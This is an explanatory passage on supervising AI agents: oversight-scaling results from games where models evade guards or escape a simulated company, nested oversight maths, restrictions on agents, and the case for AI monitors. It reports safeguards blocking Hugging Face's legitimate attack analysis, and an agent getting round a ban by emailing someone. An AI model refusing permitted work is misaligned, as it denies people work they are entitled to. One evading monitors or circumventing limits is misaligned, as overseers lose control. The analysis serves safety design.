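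In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how the chance of successful oversight changes with the capability gap between the overseer and the model it oversees. Language models played games in which a "Guard" tried to stop a "Houdini" from getting past it. The team rated each model using Elo, the system used for chess players, in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to win one game in 11.

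They calculated the Guard's chance of success when the Houdini's general ability was 400 points higher.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

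All four results are poor, and they get worse as the gap widens. Debate has a much higher success rate than the other games, but a judge who guesses would be right half the time.

These figures already assume the best number of steps in nested scalable oversight, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of a still stronger one. Each step is easier than one big jump, but all of them must succeed, so their probabilities multiply. Whether extra steps help depends on how hard checking is compared with evading the check. If skill at checking and skill at evading both rise point for point with general ability, the team's formula gives the following chances of success for a total gap of 400 points.

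| Steps | Checker and evader equally good at equal ability | Checker 400 points better at equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

Adding layers of AI supervisors makes oversight worse if checking has no natural advantage over evading. If it has one, a few layers help, but too many can undo the gain. A company that wants several layers should therefore look for tasks in which checking is much easier than evading, such as comparing two sets of billing totals.

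The success rates are not reliable forecasts for real agents. Engels and colleagues told models to behave deceptively in simplified games, and they tested only single steps, then calculated the result of several. They measured general ability by people's votes on chatbots, which is a rough guide. Some results are also less worrying than they first seem. For example, more capable models were better at planting hidden faults mainly because their sabotaged programs worked more often. When the programs worked, these models were no better at hiding the fault. The more durable finding is that the advantage differs greatly between tasks, so success at checking one kind of work is weak evidence of success at checking another.

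### Reducing what needs supervision

All of these methods are meant to supervise the work agents already do. A company can also restrict the agents so that fewer of their actions could cause serious harm, though each restriction has a drawback.

| Restriction | Example | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The billing agent can read the old database but not change it | The agent can't correct errors it finds there |
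| Reversible actions | Deleted records stay recoverable for 30 days | Storage costs money, and private data stays longer |
| Spending and rate limits | An agent may issue 20 refunds an hour of up to $50 each | Larger refunds and busy periods need a person |
| Time limits | The agent stops after eight hours until somebody renews its permission | Long jobs wait overnight |
| Fewer agents | The company runs 50 agents instead of 1,000 | It loses most of the output |

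Permissions and limits work best when separate software enforces them. Foster argues that nobody can check every plan an agent might generate, but engineers can build a small, trusted program that refuses certain actions whatever the agent proposes. They then have to verify only that program. Similarly, when one agent delegates to another, the second should receive only part of the first one's permissions and budget.

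Limits also cap the harm agents can do before anyone notices. An agent restricted to 20 refunds an hour of up to $50 each can lose at most $1,000 an hour in refunds, or $4,000 between checks if the supervisor looks every four hours. If 100 agents share a fault, they can lose up to $400,000 between checks, so the company would also need a limit on the whole fleet. A person must still approve larger refunds. If 2% of 1,000 daily refunds exceed $50, the supervisor gets 20 requests a day, which she can probably read properly.

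People have more time to correct an agent's mistake if the action can be reversed, but only some actions can be. For example, a company can restore a deleted record, but it can't take back an email that a customer has already read.

A capable agent may also find a way around a restriction. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that is forbidden to take an action but can send email, so it persuades someone else to take the action. Restricting whom the agent can contact would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from asking a customer about a disputed bill.

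Running fewer agents is the most dependable restriction because it doesn't require predicting what will go wrong. In the false-alarm example, each agent produces about five alerts a day, so two reviewers could handle 47 agents even with the 1% false-alarm rate. The agents would also have fewer opportunities to affect one another, since going from 1,000 agents to 47 reduces the number of possible pairs from 499,500 to 1,081. But they would do 95% less work, which few companies will accept unless mistakes are very damaging.

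### Whether AI should check AI

There are good reasons to doubt that AI can safely supervise AI. A monitor is also fallible, so somebody has to supervise it too. It may make the same mistakes as the agent, and people may stop checking the agent's work because they rely on the monitor. CSIRO's Liming Zhu writes that safety can't depend on one AI becoming perfectly trustworthy. Monitor-like safeguards can also block legitimate work. Zhu describes this happening when Hugging Face tried to use leading AI models to analyse the attack on its systems. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers.

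The case for AI monitors rests mostly on the volume of actions. If agents took 500,000 actions a day and each took thirty seconds to read, people would need nearly 4,200 hours a day to read them all, which is about 700 reviewers working six hours each. Srikumar and Nguyen consider AI the more effective way to flag problems at this scale. They also argue against relying on restrictions instead, because restrictions work only against failures somebody has predicted, while monitoring can catch others. This is partly right. A spending limit would not stop an agent from sending a harmful email, but it would cap losses even from causes nobody predicted.

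Two reviewers can't check the work of 1,000 agents alone, but the company chooses how many agents to run. People who see no alternative to the monitor usually treat that number as fixed. For work such as moving large sums of money, the company could run 47 agents instead, or require a person to approve each payment. It should compare the monitor with these options as well as with a tired person who approves everything.

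The evidence supports using AI monitors for frequent mistakes that are easy to recognise and undo, since even a monitor that misses 17% of dangerous actions catches far more than Anthropic's testers did. The doubts about AI monitors matter more for rare and irreversible harm, where a 17% miss rate would be unacceptable and random audits of the monitor would probably not find the misses in time. Zhu proposes combining AI supervisors with software rules, reversible actions and human approval for critical steps. This makes sense because a rule that blocks all payments above $50 doesn't depend on interpreting a user's instructions, so it is unlikely to fail for the same reason as an AI monitor.
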